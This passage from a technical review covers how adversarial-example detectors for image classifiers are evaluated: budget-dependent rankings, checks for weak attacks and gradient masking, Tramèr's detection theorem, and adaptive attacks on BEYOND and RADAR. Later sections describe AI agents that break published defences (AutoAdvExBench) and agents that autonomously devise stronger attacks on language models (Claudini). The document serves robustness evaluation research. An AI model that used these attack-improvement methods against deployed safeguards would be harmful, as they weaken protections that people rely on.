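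The difference in robust accuracy between two budgets in the same row estimates the share of images for which the smallest successful perturbation lies between them. At an FPR of 5%, this share is 41% for ContraNet but only 4% for the version with the adversarially trained classifier. For DLA, it is 17% at an FPR of 5% and 42% at an FPR of 50%. So at an FPR of 50%, much of DLA's drop comes from images on which the attack fails at 0.01 but succeeds before 8/255, as in the linear illustration.

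### Rankings that depend on the cell

At ε = 0.01, SID is ahead of SPAM at an FPR of 5% but behind it at 50%. At an FPR of 50%, SID is 16 points ahead of Trapdoor at ε = 0.01 but 6 points behind at ε = 8/255. Among the four older detectors, SPAM ranks third in the first column and first in the last. All four score zero in the third column, so that column can't be used to rank them, because a budget of 8/255 is too large to separate them at that threshold.

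The gaps between defenses change in size even where their ranking stays the same. Using an adversarially trained classifier raises ContraNet's score by 3.5 points at ε = 0.01 and an FPR of 50%, but by 51.6 points at ε = 8/255 and an FPR of 5%. Someone who saw only the first figure might reasonably conclude that adversarial training wasn't worth the loss in clean accuracy.

The ranking of classifiers without detectors can also change as the perturbation budget grows. Risse and colleagues compared four training methods for robust classifiers on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training had the highest robust accuracy of the four at a budget of 1/255 (62%) and the lowest at 8/255 (8%). Robust accuracy with KW, a method that trains on a guaranteed bound on the loss, fell from 57% to 27% between the same two budgets.

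The training budget can produce such crossings. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, compared two classifiers trained on PGD attacks, one at 8/255 and the other at 16/255. Under a strong gradient attack at 8/255, the first scored 49.0% and the second 46.7%. At 16/255, the first fell to 15.8% and the second to 26.7%. Training at the larger budget also lowered clean accuracy by 16 points. Risse and colleagues also saw curves on two other datasets change slope at about the training budget, possibly because training had moved the decision boundaries just beyond it. If so, a score at exactly that budget would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

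Accuracy curves may cross less often among modern classifiers at larger budgets. Scionis and colleagues evaluated 30 robust classifiers and found only one pair whose L∞ curves crossed beyond the usual reference budget. But over the full range of budgets, all ten of their ImageNet classifiers moved by at least two places in the L∞ ranking.

### Why two budgets are too few

Bryniarski and colleagues tested at two budgets so that they could attack each detector within the limits its designers had considered and also compare different defences at a standard limit. By contrast, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of the 22 papers they checked on adversarial robustness, from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, reported a single budget. They also found that the usual choices for each dataset had become customary without anyone giving reasons for them.

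Robust accuracy measured at only two budgets doesn't show where the drop occurs. DLA's robust accuracy at an FPR of 5% reaches zero somewhere between 0.01 and 8/255 (about 0.031), but a detector that fails completely at 0.012 is much weaker than one that does so only at 0.03. Trapdoor's score is already zero at 0.01, so its drop lies at smaller budgets, which nobody reported. Risse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of budgets, one can construct two classifiers whose ranking by robust accuracy alternates from each budget to the next.

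Scores at two budgets are sometimes enough to rank two defences at every budget in between. Robust accuracy can't rise with ε, so a defence leads throughout the interval if its score at the larger budget exceeds its rival's score at the smaller one. At an FPR of 5%, ContraNet's 38.1% at 8/255 exceeds DLA's 17.0% at 0.01, so ContraNet leads DLA everywhere between the two budgets. The same test doesn't settle whether DLA leads SID at an FPR of 50%, because DLA's 13.5% at 8/255 is below SID's 23.4% at 0.01. These rankings, like the scores, hold only for the attacks that were run.

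A fuller comparison would test each combination of, for example, budgets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255 and false-positive rates of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. This would not require 30 separate experiments, because one attack per budget can supply results for all five false-positive rates. Unlike 0.01, these budgets are whole steps in the pixel values of an ordinary 8-bit image.

Such a grid would show the budget at which half the images are lost for each false-positive rate. If a stricter threshold raised the FPR from 5% to 50% and that budget from 2/255 to 3/255, the defender would discard another 45% of clean images to make the attacker change each pixel value by another 1/255. At an FPR of 50%, DLA must reach this halfway point between 0.01 and 8/255, since its score falls from 55.9% to 13.5% over that range, but the published results don't locate it more closely.

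The grid is also a check on the attack. True scores cannot rise along a row as ε grows, or fall within a column as the threshold becomes stricter. If measured scores break this pattern by more than sampling error, the attack's search has missed solutions.

Scionis and colleagues propose reducing the curve to one number, the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they find the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds against each defence and keep the largest of these values. These values give the curve of an imaginary best defence. The index is the area under a real defence's curve divided by the area under this one. It avoids choosing a single ε, but it has a weakness similar to AUC's, because two defences can have equal areas when one is better at small budgets and the other at large ones. Scionis and colleagues advise users to consider which part of the curve matters for their purpose.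 The index also depends on which defences are compared, and the area can include budgets at which the test itself is doubtful.

### Where a larger budget stops being a fair test

At a large enough ε, an attack can change an image's correct label. Risse and colleagues measured the L∞ distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. In a sample of 10,000 images, the closest pair was 0.27 apart, and every image was within 0.70 of an image from another class. At a budget of 0.70, an attacker could therefore turn any of these images into a clean image of another class.

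Errors can become unavoidable at a smaller budget for a classifier without a detector. If two images with different labels are 0.27 apart, their midpoint is 0.135 from each, and the classifier can't give it both labels. A detector can reject the midpoint, so the pair forces no error until the budget reaches 0.27, when the attacker can turn one clean image into the other. The smallest distance between images with different labels is 0.88 for the handwritten digits of MNIST but only 0.07, or about 18/255, for German traffic signs. A budget of 0.1 is therefore modest for the digits but too large for some traffic signs.

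A perturbation can change the label a person would give an image even when it is far too small to turn that image into another test image. On CIFAR-10, Addepalli and colleagues treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible, and they regard 32/255 as so large that the label often changes and robustness has little practical meaning. At 16/255, they find that the effect on the label depends on how the attacker makes the image. Gradient attacks on an adversarially trained classifier tend to add features of another class, so that a frog begins to look like a deer. Attacks on an ordinary classifier, or random searches that use no gradients, mostly leave the object recognisable.

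For this reason they measure robustness at 16/255 mainly with attacks that use no gradients. These attacks change fewer images' true labels, but they are also weaker. The classifier trained at 8/255 scored 26.5% under a random search at 16/255 and 15.8% under the gradient attack. Some of the 10.7-point difference may come from images whose true label had changed, and some from the random search missing valid attacks. Measuring each share would require asking people to label the perturbed images.

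Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that even perturbations of 8/255 can change the label people give an image. Their best CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labelled 73.71% of 10,000 test images under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images it had misclassified. The people averaged about 64% correct, and each did at least 21% worse than on the same images before the attack. The team counted an image as valid if two of the four labelled it correctly or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of those, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the classifier.

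Assuming people would label all the remaining images correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%. So a human-level classifier could lose nearly ten points at the standard budget while making only mistakes that people also make. The estimate is rough because only three people took part, all from the research team.

This result conflicts with the view that 8/255 is imperceptible, but the two studies attacked different classifiers. The classifiers in Addepalli and colleagues' comparison withstood about half of all attacks at 8/255, while Bartoldson and colleagues' withstood almost three-quarters. Fewer changes can fool a more robust classifier without altering what a person sees in the image, so a larger share of successful attacks do alter it.

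A budget of 8/255 is probably still fair for most of the detectors in the table, because the attacks on the older detectors and on the first version of ContraNet targeted ordinary classifiers. It is doubtful for ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier. If 28% of the successful attacks on this combination had changed the true label, the same proportion as in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, its robust accuracy would be about 92.5% instead of 89.7%. Nobody has measured the actual proportion.

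Another measure of distance would not necessarily solve the problem. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) describes an earlier experiment by Sharif and colleagues in which people could label two altered versions of a picture differently even though both were the same distance from the original. Based on its own experiments, the paper also cautions against several alternatives, including structural similarity and distances between a neural network's internal features. Of 32 papers it surveyed, 27 used pixel norms, half of them only because other papers had done so.

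High robust accuracy at a large budget is not always a good sign, because a classifier can achieve it by ignoring real changes to an image. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes MNIST digits altered so that people would read a different digit while the classifier kept its original label. Classifiers that were more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples agreed less often with 40 human judges about these images. Bartoldson and colleagues remove the images that AutoAttack can make invalid, which leaves 9,273 test images and raises their classifier's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

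## Checking a result that looks too good

A high robust accuracy can come from a strong detector or a weak attack, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 guide, lists the mistakes that most often make a defence look better than it is. It reports that each item on the list would have exposed several flawed evaluations. It also estimates that for every ten papers proposing a defence, only one re-tests existing defences, so readers often have to judge a result without a second test.

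Most of the checks below come from that guide, adapted to detectors. The checks on budgets and weaker attacks need only a paper's published results, while the others need the detector's code.

### Budgets and weaker attacks

**Attack success should not fall as ε grows.** If it does, the search has missed solutions at the larger budget. A one-point rise in robust accuracy, like Trapdoor's at an FPR of 50%, suggests a slightly imperfect search, but a ten-point rise would be a reason to distrust the whole row of results.

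**A very large budget should defeat almost any defence.** At ε = 0.5 the attacker can turn every image grey, which leaves a classifier alone guessing, but a detector can reject grey images. To be sure of beating a detector, the attacker must be able to replace the image with a clean one from another class, which ε = 1 always allows. Even a detector with an FPR of 50% accepts half of all clean images, so the attacker only has to pick one that it accepts. Robust accuracy at ε = 1 should therefore be practically zero. If it is much higher, the attack has missed a solution that requires no gradients.

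The adaptive Carlini–Wagner attack on ContraNet fails this check, because it had no size limit and still succeeded on fewer than half of the images. For attacks without a limit, the 2019 guide recommends reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate, which should always be 100%. (The check is harder to use on language models. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, a 2025 paper, points out that even unlimited attacks on them often fail without a lot of manual work.)

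**An adaptive attack should succeed at least as often as a non-adaptive one.** An attacker who knows about the detector can always run an attack that ignores it. If the adaptive attack succeeds less often at the same budget and threshold, either its loss function is misdirecting the search or the two attacks have different goals. Different goals may explain why AutoAttack was more effective than the adaptive attack against ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier.

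The same reasoning applies to other pairs of attacks. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that can only send queries. All of them should beat random noise, which the guide suggests testing with a few hundred thousand random changes to each of about a hundred images. Comparing the attacks image by image works best, because any image on which only the weaker attack succeeds is a clue to what is wrong with the stronger one.

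### Steps, restarts and step size

**More steps and restarts should eventually stop helping the attack.** An attack that stops too early makes any detector look robust. Doubling the number of steps until the success rate stops rising avoids this problem. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, gradient attacks usually level off within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1/255, but the guide cites work in which some attacks needed a million. An attacker who can run 100 steps can almost always run 1,000, so a short attack is hard to justify. The guide also reports that using at least ten random starting points has worked well.

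*Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a tool for automated robustness tests, includes a more direct measure, the first-order stationary condition. For an untargeted attack that has reached x′, it is

ε‖∇L‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇L,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x′ and ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is the amount by which the loss could still rise within the budget if it were linear. It is zero when every pixel value has already moved as far as it may in the helpful direction, and a large value means that the attacker stopped too soon. But a gradient that has shrunk to almost nothing also gives a value near zero, even if the attack has got nowhere.

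**The step size must suit ε.** Forty steps of 0.0001 can move a pixel value by at most 0.004, so if ε is 0.01, the attacker leaves more than half of the permitted change unused. If each step instead moves every value by a fixed amount of at least 2ε, clipping sends the value to one end of its permitted range every time. The attack then never tries the values in between, which may be the ones that get an image past the detector.

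This mistake is easy to make when plotting robust accuracy against ε. A step size of 2/255 is a quarter of ε when ε = 8/255 but twice ε when ε = 1/255, so the step size should shrink with ε. Halving or doubling a well-chosen step size should change the success rate very little. The guide also suggests plotting the attacker's loss at each iteration and trying a smaller step size if the loss does not mostly improve.

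Details of the code also matter. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes PGD evaluations as particularly sensitive to settings and implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that unverified code and unequal computing budgets can give a false sense of security. Their framework, AttackBench, runs existing implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions and ranks them by how close they come to the best result. A researcher with a new attack on detectors can run a smaller check by first trying it on a detector that others have broken. For example, the attack should reduce Trapdoor's robust accuracy to about 0% at ε = 0.01 and an FPR of 5%.

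### Gradients that carry no information

**Gradients must carry information.** An attack can pass the tests on steps and step size and still fail because its gradients don't help it find adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking, and rounding, random choices and saturated functions can all cause it. The clearest sign is that gradient-free attacks succeed where gradient attacks fail. *Auto-ART* tests for this automatically, using a threshold of 0.15 on the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. The test can miss gradient masking in a randomised defence because randomness also weakens most gradient-free attacks.

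It helps to disable parts of the defence and rerun the attack. If the threshold φ is so high that the detector rejects nothing, an adaptive attack should succeed about as often as plain PGD does on the classifier alone. If the detector is randomised, the evaluator can also fix its random numbers. If the attack still fails after these changes, the attack itself is probably faulty.

AutoAttack covers several of these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its strengths as fixed settings, automatic convergence checks and a varied set of four attacks, one of which, Square Attack, uses no gradients. But gradient masking can still make AutoAttack overestimate robustness, as it did with MeanSparse, a method that adds an operator to a trained classifier to suppress small variations in its features. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, AutoAttack gave MeanSparse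 a robust accuracy of 75.28%, compared with 73.71% for the original classifier. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, the MeanSparse figure fell to 73.10%, below the original classifier's, when the attacker replaced the operator's gradient with a smooth approximation. RobustBench also records a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

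A defence can fail a check and still contain a good idea. Tramèr and colleagues say this of the thirteen defences they attacked, because their aim was to test the original evaluations. Passing every check does not prove robustness either. According to the 2019 guide, completely ineffective defences could meet all of its recommendations, while some of the strongest, including Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, do not meet every one. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) argues that standard evaluations are still too coarse and supplements them with worst-case probes, or canaries, at training time.

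### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

These checks can expose a weak attack, but they don't show how much robustness to expect from a detector. Tramèr proved a theorem that lets us compare detectors with robust classifiers, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly. The theorem uses his measure of robust accuracy with detection, which lets the system reject altered images but requires it to label the clean image correctly.

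The theorem starts from F, a classifier with a detector, whose robust accuracy with detection is r at distance ε. From F one can build a classifier C that never rejects an input and has a robust accuracy of at least r at distance ε/2. Given an input z, C works as follows.

1. Run F on z. If F returns a label, return that label.
2. If F rejects z, search all images within ε/2 of z for one that F accepts, and return its label.
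3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

To prove the theorem, take any clean image x, with correct label y, on which F is robust at distance ε. Let z be any altered version of x within ε/2. We need to show that C labels z as y.

If F accepts z, it must give the label y, because z is within ε of x and F is robust there. If F rejects z, the search in step 2 always finds something, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and F accepts x. The search may find some other image w instead. But w is within ε/2 of z, so

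‖w − x‖ ≤ ‖w − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

F accepts w, and w is within ε of x, so F must again label it y. C therefore labels z correctly in every case, and it is robust at ε/2 on every image where F is robust at ε. The proof works for any distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality.

Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many. The clean image corresponds to the original message, and the attacker's change corresponds to the errors.

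Nobody could run C in practice. At ε = 8/255, step 2 searches all images within 4/255 of z. Each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine whole-number settings, so the search could cover up to 9³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,900 digits.

Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects every input that has an image within ε/2 that the classifier labels differently. It is also slow, and it lowers clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computing time.

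Defences with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this pattern closely. On CIFAR-10, the best such classifier that Tramèr cites reached 39% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a detector with the same kind of guarantee reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those sizes, robust accuracy was 33% for classification at 8/255 and 32% for detection at 16/255.

### Fourteen published detectors

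Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 detectors. He calculated the robust accuracy with detection implied by each detector's published results, then compared it with the accuracy of the best robust classifier he knew of at half the perturbation budget. For 12 of them, the results implied a more robust classifier than any then known, though none of the papers mentioned this. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10.

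| Detector's budget ε | Implied accuracy at ε/2, at least | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| L∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% |

The size of the excess varies widely. One ImageNet detector implied an accuracy of 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier. A detector for the handwritten digits of MNIST implied 74%, compared with 0% for the best classifier. Its L2 budget of 8.9 was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often have replaced an image with a clean image of a different digit.

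Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. Tramèr treated those results as claims about every attack within the budget. Anyone who relies on such a detector for security makes the same assumption, though it may seem harsh on papers that claimed less.

The noise-based detector by Roth and colleagues, at 8/255, is the only CIFAR-10 detector below the record. Its claim looked plausible by this comparison, but Tramèr and colleagues had already found an attack that it never caught. The comparison can therefore give grounds for doubting a result but can't confirm one.

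### The objection about computation

It may not seem surprising that a classifier with unlimited computing time would beat the ones we can run. If it isn't surprising, a detector could be as good as its designers say without implying anything remarkable.

Tramèr replies that nobody knows how to turn extra computation into robustness, and that the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that a more robust classifier needs more training examples, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. The classifier C needs no more training data than the detector. It also uses its unlimited computation only after training, on top of a detector that runs at normal speed, so it should be weaker than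 a classifier with unlimited computation during training.

This is an argument from experience, and Tramèr says the answer isn't known. Other researchers have constructed artificial problems for which robust classifiers exist but take too long to compute. For guaranteed defences, Tramèr accepts that extra computation would probably help, because one could in principle check every image within the perturbation budget.

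Later results complicate the claim about data a little. The top classifier on RobustBench trained on 300 million synthetic images, so computation can partly make up for a shortage of real images. But that computation took place before and during training, and C doesn't have that advantage. The theorem is still a good reason to examine a surprising detector more closely, but not a sufficient reason to reject it.

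### ContraNet's claim under the same test

Yang and colleagues reported their highest scores for ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier. At 8/255 and an FPR of 5%, the adaptive attack succeeded on 10.2% of images. The classifier alone labelled 85.28% of clean images correctly. Subtracting the false positives and the successful attacks gives

85.28% − 5% − 10.2% ≈ 70%.

This implies, by the theorem, that a classifier exists with a robust accuracy of at least 70% at a perturbation size of 4/255. The best classifier of 2021 trained without external data reached about 79%, so the claim passes this check.

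The theorem covers any wrong label, but Yang and colleagues used targeted attacks, so the 70% figure assumes that untargeted attacks would not succeed more often. AutoAttack's 15.04% success rate suggests that they would. Replacing 10.2% with 15.04% lowers the implied accuracy to about 65%, which is even less surprising.

Subtracting the three kinds of failure separately can also make the result too low, since one image may fail in more than one way and be subtracted more than once. ContraNet's results on clean images suggest that the combined system correctly labels and accepts about 81% of them. With the 10.2% figure, the implied accuracy would exceed 79% only if about four-fifths of the successful attacks were on images that the system mislabels or rejects even without an attack. That much overlap is possible but unlikely.

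ContraNet's earlier scores do less well. Beside an ordinary classifier with a clean accuracy of 95.50%, it had a robust accuracy of 89.49% against the most damaging of three L∞ attacks that ignored it. If that had held against every attack, it would have implied

95.50% − 5% − 10.51% ≈ 80%

at 4/255, slightly better than the best robust classifier of the time and without any adversarial training. A reader could have suspected from this alone that a better attack existed. Yang and colleagues' own adaptive attack then reduced robust accuracy to 38.1%, which implies only about 29%.

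### The best robust classifiers in 2026

The comparison needs an up-to-date record. In April 2026, RobustBench's best classifier for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was still Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 model, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counts 98 robust classifiers on that part of the leaderboard, none newer than 2024. It lists MeanSparse first, at 75.28%, a figure that predates the better attack.

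A detector tested at 8/255 should be compared with the best robust classifier at 4/255, but RobustBench has no CIFAR-10 ranking at that perturbation size. Robust accuracy can't rise as perturbations get larger, so the leading classifier's accuracy at 4/255 must lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its 93.68% on unperturbed images. Linear interpolation gives about 84%. This is a rough estimate, but the classifier that Tramèr used in 2022 lost accuracy at a fairly steady rate, with 85% at 2/255, 79% at 4/255 and 59% at 10/255. Anyone with the published model could measure its accuracy at 4/255 directly.

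The amount of training data also matters. Tramèr's 79% comes from a classifier trained without external data, while the current leader used 300 million extra images. A detector trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images would still be suspect if its results implied an accuracy of 84%.

In Bunzel's figures, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers label 93.65% of clean images correctly on average, while the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% correctly. If a detector paired with that ordinary classifier rejected 5% of clean images, users would get a correct label for about 94.5% of all clean images, hardly more than a robust classifier gives them without rejecting any.

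### AI agents as evaluators

Few researchers re-test published defences, so it would help if AI agents could do it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how well they can. It contains 51 implementations of defences from real research code and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. For each one, an agent gets the code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return altered images that fool the defence. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its original level.

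The agent had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, attack it in one step and extend that attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, the best model on real code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defences. Many of its failures were the kind that the gradient check is meant to catch. In one case, a component had no usable gradient, so the agent invented one that simply returned the sum of the input pixels. When a defence had misleading gradients, the agent never found the right fix. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have.

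The results improved within months. In the conference version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the exercises. These agents are now well over a year old, and current models are much better at long software tasks, so agents today could probably break far more than 37% of the real defences.

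By 2026, agents could also improve on the attacks themselves. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that were given a library of existing attacks on language models, the attacks' earlier results and a fixed computing budget. Without human help, they proposed new algorithms, tested them and built on the best ones. The resulting attacks did significantly better than all 30-plus existing methods. The same loop could work on image detectors, which the experiment did not involve, because a program can score each attempt automatically.

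Some tests of agents are too weak to show whether an agent can evaluate a detector. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses a one-step attack as its main gradient test. The 2019 guide warns against relying on that attack alone, because many weak defences stop it almost perfectly.

An agent's successes are easy to verify. A separate program can check that each image stays within ε, gets a wrong label and passes the detector at the frozen threshold, however the agent found it. A failure is weaker evidence about the detector, since the agent may have made any of the mistakes described above. Running the same agent with the same computing budget on every detector would at least reduce the differences in skill and effort that come with hand-designed attacks.

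## Detectors designed to withstand adaptive attacks: BEYOND, RADAR and work of 2025 and 2026

Since Orthogonal PGD broke Trapdoor, DLA and SID, designers have tried three main ways of resisting an attacker who knows the detector. BEYOND (2022) combines two tests chosen so that evading one should make the other harder to evade. RADAR (2024) and signature-guided verification (2026) train on attacks aimed at the detector, and USAD (2026) pools evidence from many images. Some recent detectors have not been tested against an adaptive attack. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), for example, tests its detector, U-CAN, only against attacks that were not designed to evade it.

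| Detector | What it judges | Adaptive attacks in its designers' tests | ε | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEYOND | single images | Orthogonal and Selective PGD | 0.01 and 8/255 | 5% and 50% |
| RADAR | single images | Orthogonal and Selective PGD | 0.01 to 16/255 | 5% and 50% |
| Signature-guided verification | single images | PGD and two relatives | 8/255 | about 5% |
| USAD | batches of images | PGD with five steps | 4/255 | 5% of clean batches |
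| U-CAN | single images | none | – | not fixed |

All the results below come from the detectors' own designers, and none from an outside attacker.

### BEYOND: an image and fifty altered copies

BEYOND uses a self-supervised model, a network trained without labels to produce similar internal representations for an image and altered copies of it. A layer added by He and colleagues, two of whom also worked on ContraNet, turns these representations into labels. The detector checks an input x in four steps.

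1. Make 50 copies of x by flipping, cropping, recolouring and removing colour, in fixed combinations.
2. Label each copy with the self-supervised model, and count the copies whose label matches the one that the classifier gave x.
3. Compare the representation of x with that of each copy, and count the copies whose cosine similarity is high enough.
4. Reject x if either count is too low.

Suppose that an attacker alters a picture of a ship so that the classifier labels it "horse". Cropping and recolouring weaken the perturbation, so the self-supervised model might still label 45 of the 50 copies "ship". Only five copies would then match the classifier, and BEYOND would reject the image. (The published pseudocode counts the copies with low similarity in step 3, which would reverse the test, but He and colleagues also write that BEYOND rejects images with poor similarity.)

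On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, BEYOND detected 82.8% of PGD attacks that were not designed to evade it at an FPR of 5%, and 69.5% at an FPR of 3%. The adaptive attacks gave the following robust accuracies.

| Attack on BEYOND | Classifier | ε = 0.01, FPR 5% | ε = 0.01, FPR 50% | ε = 8/255, FPR 5% | ε = 8/255, FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal PGD | ordinary | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
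| Selective PGD | ordinary | 79.6% | 97.5% | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| Orthogonal PGD | adversarially trained | 96.3% | 99.3% | 94.5% | 97.8% |
| Selective PGD | adversarially trained | 95.8% | 99.4% | 91.5% | 95.9% |

He et al. give 13.8% as the worst case in their main text, but their appendix reports 8.0% under Selective PGD. With an ordinary classifier at 8/255, BEYOND therefore does hardly better than random rejection at an FPR of 5%, and worse at an FPR of 50%. At ε = 0.01 it is about as robust as ContraNet, which scored 79.3% at an FPR of 5%. At 8/255 ContraNet scored 38.1%, a lead of 30 points that a comparison at the smaller budget alone would not have shown.

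The 91.5% robust accuracy with an adversarially trained classifier overstates robustness to an attacker who accepts any wrong label. He et al. also tested four combinations of BEYOND and an adversarially trained classifier against AutoAttack, which is not designed to evade BEYOND, and robust accuracy was between 81.3% and 84.4%. The adaptive attack probably did less damage because it had to produce a chosen label, as with ContraNet.

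### Do the two gradients cancel?

He and colleagues attribute BEYOND's robustness to a conflict between its two tests. The copies weaken a perturbation, so the attacker needs a large one to give most of them the wrong label. But a large perturbation would also push the representations apart, so the attacker needs a small one to pass the similarity test. Both tests use the same underlying network, and He and colleagues conclude that the gradients of the two tests cancel each other out.

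The derivation measures similarity from the wrong starting point. Let R be the self-supervised model's representation, W the operation that makes a copy, and δ the perturbation. He and colleagues ask that the altered copy stay close to the original image, which to first order means

R(W(x + δ)) − R(x) ≈ ∇R(x) Wδ ≈ 0.

That does require Wδ to have little effect. But BEYOND never sees the original image. It compares the copy with the altered image, so with the same approximations the attacker only needs

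R(W(x + δ)) − R(x + δ) ≈ ∇R(x) (Wδ − δ) ≈ 0.

A large δ can satisfy this condition if it moves the image and its copies in the same direction. Replacing the ship with a clean photograph of a horse, for example, changes the representation completely and should still pass both tests. The two goals don't contradict each other, though they may be hard to reach together within a small budget. He and colleagues themselves found that the attack broke BEYOND completely at budgets above 16/255.

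The measurements He and colleagues report in the 2022 preprint don't show much cancellation either. They give the rate at which the two gradients conflict, which their illustration shows pixel by pixel. With a step size of 0.01, the rate was between 48.5% and 55.7% across seven budgets. If a conflict means that the gradients have opposite signs, two unrelated gradients would conflict about half the time. Even a rate of 55.7% corresponds to a cosine of only about −0.18, if the entries of the gradients are roughly jointly normal. For two gradients of equal length at that angle, a step against their sum lowers each loss 64% as fast as a step aimed at that loss alone. Perpendicular gradients would give 71%, so the conflict slows the attack only slightly.

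A test of the attack's loss supports the same conclusion. In the joint loss, α is the weight on the similarity term. The detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was as follows.

| α | 0 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC under attack | 82.0% | 63.9% | 64.6% | 76.2% | 88.6% | 92.5% |

At α = 0 the attacker ignores the similarity test. Adding the test to the loss with a weight of 1 made the attack much stronger, so the gradients did not mostly cancel. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the gain was only two points. Because the results at 1 and 10 were nearly equal, the attack could be stronger at some value between them, but He and colleagues tested none.

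Having two tests helps the defender. At ε = 16/255, an attacker could break either test alone but did worse against both together. Adding a condition that an image must meet has this effect whether or not the gradients oppose each other.

Another result suggests that the attacks on BEYOND could be improved. The adaptive attack was less effective when the detector used fewer copies, which He and colleagues attribute to a small set of copies being more varied and therefore harder to optimise against. But averaging over fewer copies also gives the attacker a noisier gradient, so the search may have worked less well. They also infer from BEYOND's failure at large perturbation budgets that its gradients are not misleading. However, the attack's success at 16/255 shows only that the gradients are useful at that budget, and an attack can still miss solutions at 8/255. An obvious next step would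 be to apply Selective PGD's rule, treating the label, the matching copies and the similar copies as three separate conditions.

### RADAR: retraining a detector on the attacks that beat it

Lapid and colleagues apply adversarial training to the detector instead of the classifier. Their method, RADAR, starts with an ordinary image network that has two outputs, "benign" and "adversarial". This detector takes the image itself as input, whereas DLA takes the classifier's activations. Lapid and colleagues first train the detector on clean images and PGD attacks, then retrain it as follows.

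1. Take a batch of clean images and attack the classifier and the current detector together with Orthogonal PGD.
2. Mix the attacked images with the clean ones.
3. Update the detector to tell the two kinds apart, and leave the classifier alone.
4. Repeat with new batches for 20 passes through the data, making new attacks against the detector each time.

The tests covered 18 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs and three datasets (CIFAR-10, photographed house numbers and 50 classes of ImageNet). The perturbation budget was 16/255.

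| Measure, range over 18 detectors | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, PGD | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| AUC, Orthogonal PGD | 0.00 to 0.61 | 0.95 to 1.00 |
| AUC, Selective PGD | 0.00 to 0.59 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| SR@5, Orthogonal PGD | 37% to 100% | 0% to 5% |
| SR@5, Selective PGD | 40% to 100% | 0% to 6% |

Before retraining, 15 of the 18 detectors had an AUC of 0.00 under both adaptive attacks, so they rated almost every attacked image as less suspicious than almost every clean one. All 18 had perfectly separated plain PGD images from clean ones. This contrast shows that the adaptive attack code worked before retraining.

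Comparing RADAR with older detectors, Lapid and colleagues report that, at an FPR of 5%, its robust accuracy under both attacks is 99.2% at ε = 0.01 and 99.8% at ε = 8/255. If these figures hold, RADAR has nearly solved the problem of detecting adversarial examples under adaptive attack.

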